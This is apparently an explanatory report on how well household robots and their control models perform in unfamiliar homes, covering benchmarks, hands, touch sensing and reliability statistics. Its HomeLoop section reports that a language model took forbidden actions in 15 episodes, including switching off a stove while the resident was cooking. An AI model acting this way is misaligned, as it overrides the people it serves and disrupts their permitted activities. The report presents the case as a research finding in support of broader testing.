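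These scores, however, don't measure performance in new homes. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (Ma, Ma and Ma, 2026) reports that the leaderboard tests models in the kitchens used for training. Some high scores elsewhere come from fine-tuning on the test tasks. *Riemann-1.0* (2026), for example, reports 62.6 percent for a WAM fine-tuned on all 50.

The results from Ma and colleagues also show how much a score can depend on the evaluation. Their policy scored 8.3 percent in their own evaluation and 23.6 percent when the benchmark's organisers ran the same submission. The organisers allow policies 50 percent more time than in the original experiments, but their published notes do not establish why the scores differ. Even in the organisers' run, 11 of the 50 tasks had a success rate of zero.

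A different kind of system has scored higher in unfamiliar kitchens. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), from the company StellarEdge AI, describes a robot-use agent with no learned policy that completed 73.2 percent of the tasks there and 57.5 percent of the untrained combinations. Its language model measures the scene and plans each movement afresh, so it does not depend on having trained in a similar kitchen. The test was smaller, with five attempts per task against the 50 that Shu and colleagues used, and the simulation pauses while the model inspects its plans, which would not happen in a real kitchen.

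Nasiriany and colleagues tested whether this carries over to a physical kitchen, using a real arm on four tasks with 20 attempts at each. A policy trained only on 140 real demonstrations succeeded 61.8 percent of the time on average. Adding simulated practice raised this to 79.8 percent. The simulator evidently resembles reality closely enough to be useful for training, but a test in one kitchen is little evidence of how well the policy would work in others.

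The other large simulated test of housework is BEHAVIOR, which grew out of the survey by Li and colleagues of the chores Americans would like to hand over. Its scoring is more lenient. BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* for 2025 ranks entries by a *Q-score*, the fraction of a task's sub-goals that the policy achieved, and lists the full-task success rate separately. A robot that put 13 of 14 toys in the basket would earn about 93 percent of the credit for that task, but would earn nothing under Figure's rules. The organisers prefer the Q-score because it separates policies more smoothly than a yes-or-no count. That makes it useful to researchers comparing weak policies, but a Q-score can't be compared directly with Figure's 56 percent.

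### The same judgement in eleven houses

A robot can fail in a new home even if its hands work perfectly. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this by taking motor control out of the problem. Its simulated robot has ready-made skills for moving, looking and carrying, and a language model decides which to use. Each of 20 tasks starts with an alert from a household device or a message from a resident. A smoke alarm, for example, may mean an overheating pan, a pan on fire, a resident frying dinner or a broken sensor, and the right response differs in each case.

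Astra, the best of six models, passed 12 of the 20 tasks in the main house. It was the only one to empty the dryer when the cycle finished, and no model locked the house after the resident left. The team then tested Gemma 4 31B, a model with public weights that had passed 11 tasks in the main house, in ten other homes. They kept only the 174 combinations of home and task that a scripted program with full knowledge of the simulation could complete.

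Gemma passed 73 of them, or 42.0 percent. If it had repeated its results from the main house, it would have passed 105, or 60.3 percent. It failed 40 that it had passed in the main house and passed eight that it had failed there. The entire drop was in responding to hazards and carrying out requests. Its results for callers at the door and for falls did not change.

Of the 11 tasks that Gemma had passed in the first house, it failed nine in at least one other. Some of those failures could be chance, since a model that gets a task right 90 percent of the time would fail at least once in ten tries about 65 percent of the time, even in the same house. The fall from 60 to 42 percent is better evidence that changing houses hurt performance, because 40 losses against eight gains is too uneven to be luck.

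Gemma also made a new kind of mistake in the other homes. It took actions that a task forbade in 15 episodes, which it had never done in the main house. In seven of the eight homes where the team ran the cooking task, it turned off the stove while the resident was using it. A developer who had tested only in the main house would have thought the model too cautious. ElMallah and colleagues conclude that developers need to test such models in many homes before trusting them.

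### What goes wrong in a new home

Nasiriany and colleagues isolated a few of the causes by taking the GR00T N1.5 policy trained in the ten test kitchens and changing one condition at a time.

| What changed | Multi-step, in general training | Multi-step, not in general training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% | 42.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 38.3% | 39.2% |
| Position of the cameras | 28.8% | 31.5% |
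| Starting angles of the arm | 27.9% | 32.1% |
| Starting place of the wheeled base | 31.2% | 30.2% |

New wording hardly mattered, which fits the idea that these models learn language from the internet. Each small physical shift lowered performance by 9 to 13 points, even with the furniture and objects left untouched.

An unfamiliar home constantly produces similar shifts. If a bed is 15 centimetres lower than those in the training data, the robot has to bend further, its cameras see the pillow from a steeper angle, and its arms reach the duvet in a different pose. The folding surfaces in Figure's trial varied in height and friction, and camera images don't show friction directly. Lighting also varied, but other conditions changed at the same time, so its share of the failures is unknown.

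Moving the objects has a similar effect. In RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark, random changes to the layout cut the success rates of learned policies by up to 33.9 percent, according to the *Auriga Technical Report*. Auriga's own rate fell from 52.3 to 45.6 percent.

Appliances pose a different problem because the robot has to find the right control and move it correctly. Turning off the stove was one of GR00T N1.5's two worst single-skill tasks, with a 37 percent success rate even after practice in the test kitchens. When searing meat, it often turned the wrong knob or did not turn the right one properly. It never delivered a slice of toast, usually because it did not press the toaster's lever all the way down. It prepared coffee, a two-step task, in 13 percent of attempts because it often failed to put the mug in the right place under the machine. The policy succeeded 83 percent of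 the time at reheating a waffle, which takes four steps, so the number of steps is a poor guide to which chores will fail.

Some of these tasks remain hard for newer models. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports that a WAM scrubbed a cutting board in 90 percent of attempts but prepared coffee in 22 percent, seared meat in 16 percent and packed two identical lunches in 6 percent.

Clutter and tight spaces make it hard to pick up and place objects. GR00T N1.5 picked unreliably from a bowl crowded with sausages and sometimes put the food on the wrong plate. It also could not dependably place a container in a tight freezer compartment. Figure's *Helix Tidies the Living Room* lists scattered objects, soft items and narrow paths between the furniture as what makes an ordinary living room difficult.

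The narrow paths matter because the robot's whole body has to fit through them, and a robot on wheels also needs enough clear floor to turn. To make a bed, a robot has to go round to the far side to pull up the other corner of the duvet, and in a small bedroom that side may be a gap beside a wall. Figure argues that a humanoid suits such rooms because it can step, lean and reach with its whole body. The 67 percent result on bed-making, with varying amounts of space around the bed, gives the claim some support, but Figure did not test a wheeled robot in the same rooms.

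Training in more homes can improve a robot's performance in unfamiliar ones, but with diminishing returns. Nasiriany and colleagues trained the policy on 17 single-skill tasks in 5, 25 or 2,500 simulated kitchens, then tested it in the ten unfamiliar ones. It succeeded 29.6 percent of the time after training in 5 kitchens, 39.6 percent after 25 and 44.7 percent after 2,500.

The alternative is to let the robot practise in the home where it will work, as Figure did with Helix 02. Such practice brought large gains in the simulated kitchens, but teaching skills one after another can make a robot worse at the earlier ones. Nasiriany and colleagues trained a policy on single-skill tasks until it succeeded 41.5 percent of the time, then taught it three successive sets of longer tasks without retraining it on the old ones. Its success at the original tasks fell to 10.6 percent. Mixing all the examples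 into a single round of training also worked poorly, with an average success rate of 22.5 percent in the test kitchens, against 51.1 percent for general training followed by practice on site.

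## Hands, touch and force

Even after practising in a kitchen, a robot may not push the toaster's lever all the way down, which a person does by feel. People also rely mostly on touch to button a shirt, because their fingertips hide the button as they push it through the hole. They can take a key out of a pocket without seeing it, by feeling for a hard edge among the coins and tissues, turning the key round and drawing it out.

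### What a fingertip detects

The human hand has about 27 degrees of freedom, according to 爱范儿's *这个机器人的手，有点灵活过头了* (2026). Its skin matters as much as its joints. According to roboticist Rodney Brooks's *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), the hairless skin of one hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to gentle pressure and reveal an object's shape and texture, while others detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons register how hard the hand is pulling. If a wet glass starts to slide, the grip tightens within about a tenth of a second, before the person has thought about it.

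Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it in seven seconds. When she tried again with her fingertips anaesthetised, she could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, but she fumbled repeatedly, failed to pick up a match that had fallen on the table, and took four times as long. This is only an illustration from one person, but it shows how much an easy task depends on sensation in the fingertips.

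### Two fingers or five

Most working robots have much simpler hands. The usual design dates from the mid-1960s and has two fingers that move together and apart, which gives it a single degree of freedom. The German company Schunk sells over 1,000 varieties, so a factory can choose one that fits its parts. A household robot has to handle objects as different as duvets and pills with the same hands.

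A hand with jointed fingers can do more, but every joint adds a motor, a transmission and wiring that can fail. Brooks wrote that nobody had yet built jointed fingers with the strength, robustness and working life that industry needs. In an IEEE Spectrum article a year later, Alberto Rodriguez of Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid Atlas, said that hands are "a ruthless design trade-off" and that many current designs give up reliability and ease of manufacture. The article, quoted in Lee's *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (2026), concluded that human-sized hands turn out very fragile or very expensive, probably both, and for now suit only research and demonstrations.

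Boston Dynamics compromised between dexterity and robustness when it gave one version of Atlas's gripper seven degrees of freedom, touch sensors and cameras in the palm. The company's *Ask a Roboticist* explains that a hand for Atlas has to lift heavy objects and survive being knocked against a table.

Force is also harder to control with more fingers. A two-finger gripper only has to regulate how hard it squeezes, though many grippers do not measure even that. A hand with separate fingers can hold a spray bottle and pull its trigger at the same time, but the policy then has to get many forces right at once. A hand with more joints is also harder to seal against water. 1X, a Norwegian-American company, is offering its NEO humanoid for $20,000, so the hands must cost far less than that to make unless the company sells at a loss.

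People can do a wide range of daily tasks with a prosthetic hook, and so can people operating robots remotely with simple two-fingered, single-joint grippers. When a robot fails with the same gripper, the cause is often its control policy.

### The NEO hand

The most ambitious attempt to avoid the trade-off in a household product is the hand that 1X announced in July 2026. According to 1X's *NEO’s Hands* (2026), the motors sit in the forearm, like the muscles that provide much of a person's grip strength, and pull artificial tendons that run through the wrist to the fingers. This keeps the fingers light.

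Low gear ratios let a robot hand's joints sense force. Most robot hands use small, fast motors with gears that slow them down 100 or 200 times, and friction in the gears absorbs a light push on the finger before it reaches the motor. 1X uses ratios of only about 5:1 to 15:1, so a push on a finger turns its motor. This lets the controller measure the force and the finger give way. In the company's slow-motion footage, the fingers yield to a hammer blow and a closing drawer.

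Sensors in the skin measure pressure, contact location and *shear*, the sideways pull that builds up before an object slides. 爱范儿 gives the example of a grape about to slip from the fingers. Squeezing harder would crush it, so a robot that detects the slip could turn its wrist and support the grape from below.

humanoid.guide's *NEO Gets New Hands* reproduces the specifications and marks them as the manufacturer's own. 1X's announcement cites no outside test of any of them.

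| Property | 1X's figure | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | 22 in the fingers and palm, 3 in the wrist | About 27 in a human hand |
| Finger force | Up to 45 newtons | The weight of about 4.6 kg |
| Position accuracy | ±0.2 mm | About the thickness of two sheets of paper |
| Working life of the wrist | More than 2 million cycles under load | About two years at one movement every ten seconds, eight hours a day |
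| Water resistance | IP68, the rating for dust-tight equipment that survives immersion | A hand that can work in a full sink |
| Production | Hundreds made, capacity for 10,000 in 2026 | |

The accuracy figure describes how precisely the hand can place its fingers. A robot putting a key into a lock also has to see the lock and move its arm, and errors in seeing and moving are usually larger. The wrist figure doesn't measure how long the tendons or skin will last, though 1X says it has also put components and whole fingers through millions of cycles.

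In the launch video, NEO's hands screw in a light bulb, pick grapes and zip up a jacket. 爱范儿 reported that, according to WIRED, engineers had pre-programmed some of the movements and people had teleoperated others. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, noticed that the building blocks were the large Duplo kind. The video is good evidence that the fingers can reach the right positions with enough force, but it provides almost no evidence that NEO can do these jobs alone. 1X claims that, with these hands, data is the only remaining barrier to what its robots can do, but even if the company is right about the hardware, that barrier is still large.

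At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, the robot maker AgiBot won the cable-connection, nail-fixing and bottle-opening events with a multi-fingered hand. A person wearing MANUS gloves controlled the hand in real time, according to the glove company's *Gold Medals at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games*.

Figure's humanoid robot, Figure 03, has fingertip sensors that respond to forces as small as three grams and palm cameras that show objects the hand blocks from the head cameras' view. Running the Helix 02 controller without teleoperation, the robot unscrewed a bottle cap, took a single pill out of an organiser and pushed 5 ml out of a syringe. Figure released videos of these tasks but gave no success rates.

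### Why Brooks expects training on video to fail

Many developers hope to teach robots such skills with video of people at work, the method behind Figure's Index. Brooks argued that this method cannot produce dexterity because video does not capture touch. He called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect that humanoids will do people's manual work as well and more cheaply within decades.

The companies take encouragement from neural networks that learned to transcribe speech, label images and write text from large amounts of data, apparently with little help. Brooks points out that in each case engineers first put the data into a form suited to human perception or language. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using methods telephone engineers developed to keep voices intelligible. Image networks kept neighbouring pixels together and were built to detect the same pattern anywhere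 in the picture, an idea inspired by the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models split text into common word parts.

People have recorded sound and pictures for more than a century, but they have no standard way to record touch and play it back. Since human dexterity depends on touch, Brooks concludes that developers are collecting the wrong data, however much they collect.

He adds that they may also be learning the wrong thing, because people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, rather than simply turning each sensation into a movement.

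Brooks has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment. Many recent image models, including those inside VLAs, also weaken his historical argument, because they have much less built-in knowledge of how pictures work than the networks he describes and make up for it with data. His claim about missing information is harder to dismiss, because training cannot recover a force that left no trace in the recording. Experiments can test whether forces leave a visible trace, and a colleague of his had just proposed a suitable set.

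### Fifteen household tests

In September 2025 Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks at Robust.AI, published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a list of 15 tasks that he performed himself. He chose them to defeat robots trained by demonstration, which in his view had no force feedback at the wrists, limited finger control, no sense of touch and precision of only one to three centimetres. To win a medal, a team had to send an uncut, real-time video of a general-purpose robot doing the task autonomously in at most ten times Holson's time.

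Three months later, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) presented attempts at most of the tasks on the list. The company had fine-tuned its π0.6 model on each task, using under nine hours of data for most of them. The table combines its results with those of other teams.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Round-knob push door: IHMC Robotics, in 18 seconds | Self-closing push door: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
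| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out and fasten a button: unclaimed |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence, in an easier version |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog-waste bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange without tools: Physical Intelligence succeeded only with a tool |
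| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off its own gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

The medal for the original version of the key task was still unclaimed when Holson published a second list, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, a few months after the first. In that version, someone drops a keyring into one of the robot's hands, and the robot has to use the key without help from the other hand. Physical Intelligence's robot instead picked the key up from a table and turned it round with both grippers.

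Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* credits Physical Intelligence with 11 of the 15 tasks. That total seems to include the orange task, which the company does not count because its robot used a metal tool. By Holson's rules the figure is ten, which is still remarkable for robots with two-finger grippers and no force sensors.

Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. The newsletter *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes him admitting he was wrong to think that spreading peanut butter needed force feedback, that keys and socks needed many-fingered hands, and that a robot had to be waterproof to clean its own gripper.

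He explained to Scientific American how a robot can manage without a sense of touch. A camera on the wrist, close to the fingers, shows the rubber pads deforming as they grip. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the camera also shows the knife bending and the bread giving way. The policy learns to infer force from these visible changes, at least when a camera is in the right place.

This counts against Brooks's view that dexterous work has to wait for touch data. It is weaker evidence about training on video of people, because Physical Intelligence's robots learned these tasks from recordings of teleoperated robots, which show the robot's own pads deforming. Video from a camera on a person's head rarely shows a fingertip that clearly.

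The robots succeeded in 52 percent of attempts on average and completed 72 percent of the steps, counting partial progress. A medal requires only one good video, so a policy that fails half the time can win one. The company also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model, with no earlier robot training, on the same data, and it never completed a task. Most of the skill therefore came from the general robot data that π0.6 had already been trained on, which suggests that similar tasks will also need only hours of new data. Holson warned that the policies might still fail with a different table, lighting or sock.

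Speed has improved since. In April 2026 the Chinese company Star Motion Era announced that it had beaten Physical Intelligence on three tasks, according to gmt8press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* reports that its robot unlocked a door in 49 seconds, compared with 66 for Physical Intelligence, and peeled an orange in 1 minute 47 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 46. It peeled the orange without a tool. These are the company's best times, and neither report gives a success rate.

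Hardware stopped Physical Intelligence on two tasks, because its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange unaided. The company plans a slimmer gripper, which would solve the sleeve problem. Holson had guessed that the dress shirt task was three to ten years away, because buttons are very difficult and few strong hands are small enough for a sleeve.

Holson's second list of tests emphasizes speed, strength and moving objects within the hand. A robot has to catch a thrown egg, hammer in a nail, put a cover on a duvet, and sort five playing cards while holding them. A new cleaning task requires it to remove all of a ketchup spill, because readers had complained that robots were just waving the sponge around. Holson says today's robots have the dexterity of a three-year-old and the patience of a computer. He added a test of opening a granola bar after his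 wife, a preschool teacher, told him that small children need help with snack packaging.

Scientific American asked Brooks a similar question in April 2026, just after a humanoid robot beat the human half-marathon record. He replied that when people see a machine do one thing well, they wrongly assume it has a person's general competence. The same warning applies to demonstrations such as peeling an orange, though ten varied chores are stronger evidence of general competence than one race.

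### What touch adds

Scientific American also asked Holson how a robot without touch could find keys in a pocket, and he said nobody knows yet. The closest laboratory equivalent is taking an object out of an opaque bag. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) compared a policy that had touch sensors but no wrist cameras with one that had wrist cameras but no touch sensors. Both also had other cameras. The policy with touch sensors retrieved the object far more often.

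This is an example of *contact-rich manipulation*, work whose outcome depends on forces between touching surfaces, such as inserting, screwing or scrubbing. Other papers, including *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), *TacPAC* (2026) and *τ* (2026), trained policies for this kind of work and then removed the touch input.

| Study | Task | Success with touch | Success with cameras only |
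|---|---|---|---|
| *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* | Taking an object from an opaque bag | 82% | 50% |
| | Inserting a plug | 47% | 33% |
| | Wiping a whiteboard | 72% | 47% |
| *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling* | Average of five tasks, including screwing in a light bulb | 70% | 26% |
| *TacPAC* | Average of five tasks, including inserting an expansion card | 64% | 22% |
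| *τ* | Average of four tasks | 71% | 29% |

Only the plug result could easily be due to chance. In *τ*, the policy without touch still grasped and picked up every object. It failed only later, when it had to do something precise with the object. Cameras seem to be enough for grasping, at least on those four tasks.

Whiteboard wiping did not fit this division neatly. With touch in place of the wrist cameras, the robot picked up the eraser in 48 of 60 attempts, against 31 of 60 with the wrist cameras alone. Once it held the eraser, it wiped successfully about 90 percent of the time either way. With both touch and wrist cameras, it succeeded 39 times, slightly fewer than the 43 with touch alone, so adding sensors does not always improve a policy.

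These comparisons probably exaggerate how much touch would help in a home. The researchers picked tasks where they expected it to help, and a cameras-only version of a policy designed around touch is a weak baseline. In *TacPAC*, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which has no touch input, succeeded 36 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for both the cameras-only version of the study's own policy and an older policy that did have touch. Good general training can help more than touch input that a policy uses badly.

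*TacInno* (2026) shows how poorly policies can use touch. Researchers gave five policies 100 attempts each at lifting a can and a bottle, then repeated the test with the touch signal fixed at "no contact". One policy's success rate on the can fell only from 81 to 77 percent. Another policy, FTP-1, fell from 94 to 80 percent on the can but improved from 61 to 77 percent on the bottle. The study's own policy fell from 88 to 0 percent on the can and from 78 to 8 percent on the bottle, which shows that it relied on touch. Lifting a can does not necessarily require touch, however, since FTP-1 still succeeded in 80 percent of attempts without a working signal. A false "no contact" reading may also do more harm than having no sensor, if the policy has learned to wait for contact before it lifts.

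Touch does not seem to need the enormous data sets that vision did. *SimpleTouch* (2026) added touch to a VLA previously trained without it, using 50 demonstrations per task. The policy averaged 77.5 percent over six tasks and outperformed every policy it was compared with on each one, leading by 20 points at wiping a board. This weakens Brooks's case, because a model trained mostly on images can learn to use touch late and from little data. It also weakens the case for relying on cameras alone, since the gain was easy to obtain.

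Researchers have also begun to record touch from people. Brooks himself praised a device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that mounts a robot hand with touch sensors alongside the wearer's own and records both motion and contact as the wearer's fingers move. *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling* used human demonstrations that included touch, and its success rate rose on all three tasks as the team added more of these demonstrations to a fixed set of robot recordings. Average success fell from 70 to 42 percent when the team did not train the policy to predict upcoming touch readings, even though it still received touch data.

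Touch sensors have been slower to develop. Holson described touch technology as far behind cameras, more expensive and more delicate. *Scalable Tactile Sensing for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), by the organisers of a September 2026 workshop at IROS, a large robotics conference, similarly says that after decades of research, robotic touch still lags far behind human touch in resolution, response speed, robustness and surface coverage.

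## From one success to dependable daily work

Better hands and touch sensors make a robot more likely to get a single movement right. But a household needs whole chores done every day, and each chore takes many movements, so a robot that looks competent at every movement can still fail most of its chores.

### How small errors add up

As in the table-clearing example, a chore of *n* steps, each with probability *p* of success, succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ if one failed step spoils it. Picking up ten dishes and placing each one in the dishwasher takes 20 steps. At 95 percent per step, the robot loads all ten dishes 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent per step, 82 percent of the time. To complete 99 percent of such chores, it needs about 99.95 percent per step, or one failure in 2,000 steps.

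People fumble forks more often than that, but they notice and pick them up. Let *d* be the probability that a robot notices a failed step and is able to try it again, and let *s* be the chance that the step succeeds in the end. Either the step works at once, or it fails, the robot catches the failure, and it is back where it started:

*s* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *s*, which gives *s* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*d*)

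If each attempt at a step succeeds 95 percent of the time (*p* = 0.95) and the robot detects and can retry 80 percent of its failures (*d* = 0.8), each step eventually succeeds about 99 percent of the time. The success rate for the whole 20-step chore rises from 36 to 81 percent.

| Success per attempt at a step | 20-step chore, no retries | 20-step chore, robot catches 80% of slips | Share of slips it must catch for a 99% chore |
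|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 81% | 99% |
| 99% | 82% | 96% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99.6% | 50% |
| 99.95% | 99% | 99.8% | None |

A clumsy robot that catches nearly all its slips can therefore match a precise one that catches none. Retries also add little work. In the first row, the robot makes only about 4 percent more attempts than it would without them. The formula somewhat overestimates success, though, because it assumes that a second try is as likely to work as the first. If the gripper fails to pick up a fork wedged under a plate, it will probably fail again.

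Some errors, such as breaking a glass, oversalting soup or shrinking a jumper, can't be fixed by trying again. If one step in 1,000 ends this way, a 20-step chore can succeed at most about 98 percent of the time, however well the robot recovers from other errors. Other errors are reversible, but the robot doesn't detect them. If its cameras don't pick up the grease on a plate, it will put the plate in the cupboard dirty.

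Wrong decisions are also hard to undo. Cai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *τ0-VLA*, point out that a robot can execute the wrong subtask perfectly, and that the mistake usually becomes apparent only after the robot has changed the scene. Their system, built by AgiBot with two research institutions, tries to catch such mistakes before the robot acts. When the high-level policy is uncertain, it proposes several next subtasks, a world model generates an image of the scene each would produce, and another model scores the images. The robot made tea, prepared meals and tidied rooms in runs of up to 12 minutes, and it succeeded more often than the same low-level policy given only the overall instruction.

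### What a success rate means at home

Suppose a household robot does 20 chores a day, counting small ones such as wiping the counter. At a 56 percent success rate, which Figure's Helix 2.5 reached in unfamiliar homes, it would fail about nine times a day. At 90 percent it would fail twice a day, at 99 percent once every five days, and at 99.9 percent about once every seven weeks. Most people would probably put up with 99 percent if the failures were socks left on the floor, but not if they were pans left on the stove.

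Buyers are unlikely to make this calculation. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues recruited 112 people online and kept the 101 who completed the study properly. For each of 16 tasks from published robot research, participants saw some combination of success rates and descriptions of typical failures. They rated their confidence in the robot, then watched a video of it succeeding or failing.

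Participants trusted robots with higher success rates more, but they were less good at predicting results. When given an estimated success rate for the task, they predicted the result correctly 61.9 percent of the time. The robots succeeded about 66 percent of the time on average, so someone who always expected success would have been right slightly more often. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted neutral answers as predictions of failure.

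When participants were most confident, the estimated success rate averaged only about 76 percent. At that rate, a single attempt will probably succeed, but a robot doing 20 chores a day would fail almost five times. People who judge a robot from a single demonstration can easily miss how often it would fail in daily use.

They also wanted to know how the robot fails. Between 63 and 71 percent rated descriptions of failures as useful, and many asked for more detail, including how bad a failure could be and whether the robot could recover. In a smaller study, 14 passers-by watched a robot arm shelve cans of soup in a university lobby. One worried about a can falling on the ceramic tiles at home. Robotics papers seldom give this information in a form a buyer could use.

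### How much testing proves reliability

A robot that succeeds 99 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and a less reliable robot has a smaller chance. About 300 trials in a row without a failure are therefore enough to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that a robot succeeds at least 99 percent of the time. If it fails once, the tester needs about 470 trials in total. Showing 99.9 percent reliability with the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

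Robotics studies rarely run enough trials to show that a robot is dependable enough for daily work. In *Integration of Vision-Language-Action Control for Autonomous Forklift Unloading with Limited Real-World Data* (2026), an autonomous forklift completed all 18 of its trials, while a version trained only on real data completed half. The comparison is convincing, but 18 successes in a row show only that the true success rate is probably above 85 percent. Berkeley's robot folded 50 towels without a failure in 2010, and even that shows only that its success rate was probably above about 94 percent.

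Testing on real robots is slow because someone has to reset the scene after every trial. Figure allowed four minutes for making a bed, so 300 attempts at that pace would take 20 hours, plus the time to unmake the bed after each one. For a strict evaluation, developers would have to repeat this for every chore and every new version of the policy.

Trials also provide less information when many take place in the same home, as in Figure's test, which ran about 14 per home. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per home and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a home are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If *ρ* were 0.1, for example, ten trials in each of 30 homes would be equivalent to about 158 independent trials, while 300 trials in a single home would be equivalent to about ten.

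The owner of that one home needs to know how reliable the robot is there, so 300 trials on their own bed and dishwasher are the right evidence. At 20 chores a day, the robot would complete those trials in 15 days. A company's average over many homes is less useful to the owner, because their home may be harder for the robot than most.

Simulation could reduce the need for testing on real robots. In *SC3-Eval*, Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026) trained a video model on 381 hours of a robot clearing a table. The model takes a policy's commands and generates what the robot's cameras would show, so developers can test the policy without running the robot. Across seven policies, success rates in the generated videos correlated closely with real ones (0.93, where 1 is a perfect correlation). That is good enough to help a developer choose between two versions of a policy, but not to find one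 failure in 100. The team also tested the model only on runs of up to 20 seconds.

### Where long chores go wrong

Current models would fail many long chores even if the robot's hands worked perfectly. *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongAct, a test built from 300 household routines in simulated homes, with an average of nine goals each. One routine asks the robot to prepare a desk for study by bringing a laptop, pens and coffee and switching on the lamp. The robot picks up an object with a single command, and the simulator supplies the outline and distance of every object in view.

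GPT-5, the best model tested, worked inside a program that gave it a planner, a memory and a checker. It met 59 percent of the goals but completed only 16 percent of the routines. People steering the simulated robot with a keyboard and mouse met 93 percent of the goals and completed 67 percent of the routines.

If every goal were equally hard and independent of the others, a model that met 59 percent of its goals would complete a nine-goal routine less than 1 percent of the time. The model did far better than that, so its failures must have been concentrated in some routines. Multiplying probabilities therefore overestimates the number of spoiled chores. The clustering also suggests that the same few chores would fail repeatedly in a household, which is easier to plan around than random failures.

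The checker, which approves each step or sends it back for adjustment or replanning, corresponds to *d* in the retry formula. Zhu and colleagues removed one component at a time from a version that ran on Qwen3-VL-32B, a model with public weights. Without the checker, the share of goals met fell from 51 to 29 percent and the share of routines completed fell from 15 to 6.5 percent. Removing the planner reduced performance less, and removing the memory of past actions mostly slowed the robot.

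A language model sorted the remaining failures by cause, attributing 46 percent to carrying out a subtask, 28 percent to planning, and 26 percent to perception or memory. The share for perception or memory is surprisingly large, given that the simulator had already outlined the objects. The model being tested still had to work out which of several similar objects the instruction meant and remember where it had seen that object.

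Newer models have the same difficulties. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,350 simulated episodes with GPT-5.6 Luna across seven tasks, such as heating bread and taking it, a bottle of water and a clean towel to a bedroom desk. In some episodes the robot's memory of the home was out of date, or the object it needed was hidden in a cupboard or missing altogether.

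The simplest of three planning methods was the most successful. The model chose one action, observed the result and then chose the next. It met 72 percent of the requirements but completed only 45 percent of the tasks. The other two methods completed about a third.

The simple planner recovered well from mistakes that the simulator reported. In 46 percent of episodes it tried something impossible, such as picking up an object before going to it, but this usually only slowed it down. It did worse with mistakes that the simulator did not report. In 29 percent of episodes it put something in the wrong place, in one case leaving a package on the side table instead of the centre table. In 20 percent it left out a step, such as switching off a lamp. One of the elaborate planners sometimes stopped at the end of its list of actions without checking whether the task was finished.

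The simple planner had the opposite problem when the object was absent. It sometimes kept returning to places it had already searched, because it had no rule for when to stop. A household robot needs such a rule, or it could spend hours looking for something that someone has taken out of the house.

Neither simulation includes the hands, which add failures of their own. Tseng and colleagues tested their policies on a real robot. Four policies had to sort dishes and rubbish into two containers, and the other three had to do the same with the containers swapped. For each object, human judges recorded whether the robot followed the instruction, lifted the object and put it in the right place.

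| Policy | Followed the instruction | Lifted the object | Placed it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at the usual task | 96% | 72% | 35% |
| Worst at the usual task | 45% | 15% | 1% |
| Best at the swapped task | 93% | 79% | 45% |
| Worst at the swapped task | 68% | 11% | 6% |

The best policies nearly always understood the instruction but correctly placed fewer than half of the objects. The 20-second limit probably explains some of this, since a slow robot can run out of time before it places an object. These policies served to test the video model, so their scores are a poor guide to the best that robots can do.

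### Practice that includes failure

Good demonstrations contain few examples of the mistakes that a policy trained only on them will make. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at Physical Intelligence addressed this with a method called RECAP, described in *π*0.6* (2025). The robot attempts a chore many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes takes over by teleoperation to correct a mistake. The company then trains the policy on all of this data, including the failures.

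The difficulty is that a failed attempt contains many good movements and a successful one contains some bad ones. RECAP sorts them with a second network, which looks at the camera images and estimates how many more time steps the robot needs to finish. The policy gets credit for a movement if it brought the end closer by more than the time it took:

advantage = (steps left before) − (steps left after) − (steps used)

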